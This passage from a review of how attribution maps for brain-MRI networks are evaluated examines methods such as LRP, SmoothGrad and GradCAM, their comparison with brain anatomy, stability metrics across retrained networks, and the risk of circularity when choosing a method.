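The second row matters for LRP because Siegel and colleagues suspect that LRP places false scores around the ventricles, and the test would count those errors as hits. The test also penalises some correct maps. If a network estimated age from thinning in the temporal cortex, temporal folds would rank highest in a faithful map, and the test would count each one as a miss.

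The group reports high overlap for SmoothGrad, but as with RMA, the chart shows only rescaled values. An overlap of 50% would be three times chance but still less than a map could get by avoiding cortical folds. Siegel and colleagues describe this stage as a plausibility check rather than ground truth, which seems right, and it adds little to the evidence from the corrected measures.

### Scores that rise with age

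Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, compared attribution maps with measurements of the same people's brains. They used scans from LIFE-Adult, a population study in Leipzig, leaving 2,016 people aged 18 to 82 after exclusions, mostly for medical reasons. One set of ten networks predicted age from T1-weighted scans with an average error of 4.3 years, and another set predicted it from FLAIR scans with an average error of 4.1 years. They computed LRP maps only for scans that the networks had not been trained on.

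They added up the scores in each region and correlated the total with the region's volume or thickness across 1,855 people. The highest correlation was 0.69, for the volume of the ventricles. Correlations were also strong for temporal and parietal cortex, the grey matter of the cerebellum, and some frontal-occipital white matter tracts. They measured the tracts by how strongly water diffuses in one direction along them.

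These correlations say less about location than they seem to, because LRP divides the prediction itself among the voxels. The group fixed the network's output bias at the sample's mean age, about 57, so a person's scores should add up to roughly their predicted age minus 57. Now suppose a useless method spread that total evenly over the brain, which we can take to be 1,400 ml in everyone:

| | Predicted age | Total score | Ventricle volume | Score in the ventricles |
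|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 75 | +18 | 50 ml | +0.64 |
| Person B | 40 | −17 | 20 ml | −0.24 |

The score in the ventricles is higher in the person with larger ventricles, although the map contains no information about location. Scores from such a map would correlate with any measure that changes with age, and most strongly with those that track age closely, such as ventricle volume. The correlation between ventricle volume and predicted age, which requires no map, would be a better baseline than zero. Only a correlation clearly above that baseline, or one that held among people of the same age, would be good evidence that the scores were in the right place.

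Hofmann and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. Perivascular spaces are tiny fluid-filled channels around blood vessels, and they become more common with age. For each of 1,872 people, the group compared the average score in these spaces with the average in the rest of the brain. An evenly spread map would show no difference at any age. The networks' scores were not consistently higher in the spaces.

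The reason is unclear. The networks may not have used the spaces, or the software may have outlined them incorrectly. LRP could also have missed them, because the spaces are almost black on T1-weighted scans and LRP can give a zero-valued voxel a score of zero. The group anticipated this last problem and repeated the T1 analysis with outlines one and two voxels wider.

Hofmann and colleagues measure agreement instead of judging it by eye because, they warn, people may notice only the marks that fit their expectations. They also state the direction they expected each relationship to take. These steps protect against selective reading of the maps, but not against a correlation that age alone could produce.

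### Dementia and "proxy-ground truth"

Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025) use brain measures less directly in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*. They trained a DenseNet to distinguish healthy people from people with frontotemporal dementia and from a combined group with Alzheimer's dementia or mild memory impairment, using grey matter maps from 3,253 people in six cohorts. They computed LRP maps and measured the volume and average cortical thickness of up to 100 regions.

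They then compared ways of describing each person:

1. Divide the total LRP score in each region by the region's volume, which gives a relevance density.
2. Convert every density, volume and thickness into a W-score. This is the difference from the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and brain size, scanned at the same field strength, in units of the variation among healthy people.
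3. Keep the features that share enough information with the diagnosis.
4. Group people into clusters using only the LRP features, only the anatomical measures, or both.
5. Check how well the clusters match the diagnoses.

Adding anatomical measures, which the paper calls "proxy-ground truth", to the LRP features improved the clusters. This test does not check whether a map marks the right place. Hippocampal volume alone separates many patients from healthy people, so adding it would improve the clusters even if the LRP scores were random.

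The reverse comparison, between anatomy with LRP scores and anatomy alone, is more relevant. Even so, an improvement from adding the scores would be hard to interpret, because they come from a network trained on the diagnoses. If a region's score rises whenever the network's output for Alzheimer's disease rises, that score helps to classify patients regardless of where the region is.

Dividing a region's total LRP score by its volume can also mislead. Suppose the hippocampus shrinks from 4,000 to 3,000 mm³ while its total score stays the same. Its relevance density rises by a third, so the map appears to respond to the shrinkage. Hofmann and colleagues used the total instead, which can rise just because a region gets larger. Neither measure removes the effect of size in every case, so it would make sense to report both.

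Singh and colleagues were mainly interested in whether explanations help doctors. They turned the results into short text summaries and examples of how similar patients had progressed, then asked four radiologists and two neurologists for their views. The clinicians saw both promise and difficulties. Their views give some evidence about how useful the explanations are, but doctors can find an explanation useful even if it isn't faithful to the network.

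### Weighting regions by disease

A simple overlap score treats every region on a list as equally important, though Alzheimer's disease affects some far more than others. Chakroborty and Liu (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Protocol for Assessing the Clinical Usefulness*, weight each region based on what is known about the disease's pathology. They use several measures to compare these weights with the scores in a map, including whether the two rank the regions similarly.

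They applied five attribution methods to one pre-trained 3D DenseNet: Backpropagation (the plain gradient), Guided Backpropagation, standard GradCAM, and two related methods, Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM. Backpropagation and Guided Backpropagation agreed best with the weights, while Grad-CAM++ agreed poorly and was unstable. The protocol revealed differences that visual inspection and the usual count of top regions often missed.

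The network and the weights are the same for all five methods, so any difference in agreement must come from the methods. But the method that agrees best may not be the most faithful. A map would lose points for each diseased region it left blank, even if the network did not use that region. If this DenseNet relied on something outside the weighted regions, the most faithful map could score lowest.

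The poor result for Grad-CAM++ is consistent with GradCAM's failures on the corrected measures, where the location of the signal was much more certain. The good result for Guided Backpropagation is harder to trust, because its maps often reproduced the background in the early tests with artificial lesions. A map that merely outlined the brain's structures could agree fairly well with the pathology weights if it happened to be strong around the ventricles and the nearby medial temporal lobe.

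### Seven metrics and three yardsticks

Comparing maps with anatomy takes work, and many groups would prefer a score they could compute from the network and its maps alone. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance*, published in *Medical Image Analysis* in June 2026, examined seven such metrics. The study applied them to eight attribution methods on two prediction tasks, then checked whether maps with better scores also agreed better with three external references:

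- voxel-based morphometry, which tests voxel by voxel how the local amount of tissue relates to a disease or to age
- associations with the volumes of whole regions
- radiologists' assessments of the maps

Many widely used metrics had almost no correlation with these references. Only the stability of maps across retrained networks, called Robustness in the study, did consistently well. It also took fairly little compute. The study's recommendation is about metrics and does not establish which of the eight attribution methods is best.

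Agreement with three quite different references is better evidence than agreement with one. A plausible explanation for the agreement is that random noise in a map changes with each training run, while strong effects of disease or age are in the data every time. Maps that stay the same across runs are therefore more likely to mark those effects, which morphometry also detects.

However, none of the three references is ground truth about the model. Morphometry and regional volumes describe the patients, and radiologists judge what looks medically sensible. The result supports Robustness as a measure of plausibility, but it doesn't show that the other metrics are bad, because a metric that correctly measured faithfulness should disagree with anatomy whenever a network used something unexpected.

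The number of independent comparisons may also be small. With one value for each of eight methods, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and testing seven metrics makes it more likely that one will reach significance by chance. Using several tasks and network types adds data, but results for the same method are probably related.

### Stable and wrong

A fixed edge filter would get a perfect Robustness score because its output does not depend on the network, so retraining cannot change it. It might also agree fairly well with anatomy, since the edges of the ventricles are prominent and ventricles widen with both age and Alzheimer's disease. This is a practical concern because several attribution methods gave results much like those of an edge filter in the watermark experiment.

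A faithful method can also get a low score. Suppose the left and right hippocampus are equally useful for a diagnosis. One network relies mostly on the left, and a second, trained from different random starting weights, relies mostly on the right. The table shows how two kinds of map would divide their scores, and how similar the maps for the two networks are. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of scores, and identical maps have a similarity of 1.

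| Map | Network 1, left and right | Network 2, left and right | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Edge filter | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 |

The edge filter would rank first among these methods on stability. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, notes that a network can learn very different features each time it is trained, even with the same data and settings. It recommends drawing conclusions from the parts that maps from several models share. This is sensible for finding effects that do not depend on one training run, but the shared parts will also include any error that the attribution method makes every time.

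In the multiple sclerosis comparison, LRP and SmoothGrad gave opposite results for the ventricles. Both results recurred with a second network, so stability across networks did not show which was right.

Few brain studies have tested stability. Munroe and colleagues found no test of robustness in 62 of the 75 studies they reviewed. In three other studies, researchers trained the same kind of network on different collections of scans and concluded that the average maps were stable. In one of these, maps from ADNI and from a similar in-house collection had a correlation of 0.59. That is a clear relationship, but one set of maps accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the other.

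*Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) tests measures of a different kind of stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. One test uses a simple decision tree for which the perfect explanation is known. The other uses random numbers as explanations, which a sound measure must score as unstable. Neither test covers an explanation that is always the same, the case that matters most here, so a measure could pass both and still give such an explanation a perfect score.

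The obvious remedy is to combine the stability test with the comparison across targets, which an edge filter fails. Researchers could train several networks on each target, and a good method should give similar maps for networks that share a target and different maps for those that don't. Siegel and colleagues already trained three networks for brain age, so checking whether the maps agree for that target would require no new training.

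### Choosing the method that finds what is known

Comparisons with anatomy become circular when researchers use them to choose an attribution method and then present the chosen method's maps as evidence about anatomy. If a group picks the method that best highlights the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease, finding the hippocampus in that method's maps provides no new evidence about anatomy, and the selection can also hide discoveries.

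Suppose a network uses 17 regions, of which 15 are on the reference list and two are new findings. One method marks all 17 correctly, so its overlap with the list is 15/17, or 88%. Another misses the two new regions and marks two listed regions that the network does not use, so its overlap is 100%. The group would choose the second method and miss the new regions.

Whether a finding counts as new also depends on the reference. Hofmann and colleagues found the cerebellum more important for predicting age than they had expected. Siegel and colleagues used a list of 17 known regions, two of which are the grey and white matter of the cerebellum, so against that list the same result would count as confirmation.

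Circularity can also enter through smaller choices, as when agreement with known biology influences how researchers process the maps. Singh and colleagues used relevance density partly because earlier work had found it more closely associated with disease than the total score. Siegel and colleagues chose their cutoff partly by how well the maps overlapped with the 17 ageing regions, though this probably did little harm because the same cutoff also gave the best results on nearly all the other tasks.

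Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the method and all its settings on tasks where the location of the signal is known, then applying them unchanged to age or disease. Siegel and colleagues mostly follow this order, since they base their case for SmoothGrad on the corrected measures and lesions. Agreement with the ageing literature would then be separate evidence, if a better baseline showed that the agreement reflected more than a tendency to highlight deep structures.

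When an attribution map highlights a surprising region, such as the cerebellum, that region still needs its own test. Researchers could slightly alter the shape of the cerebellum in the scans to test whether the network uses it. They could also check, without an attribution map, whether cerebellar volume correlates with age in a new group of people.
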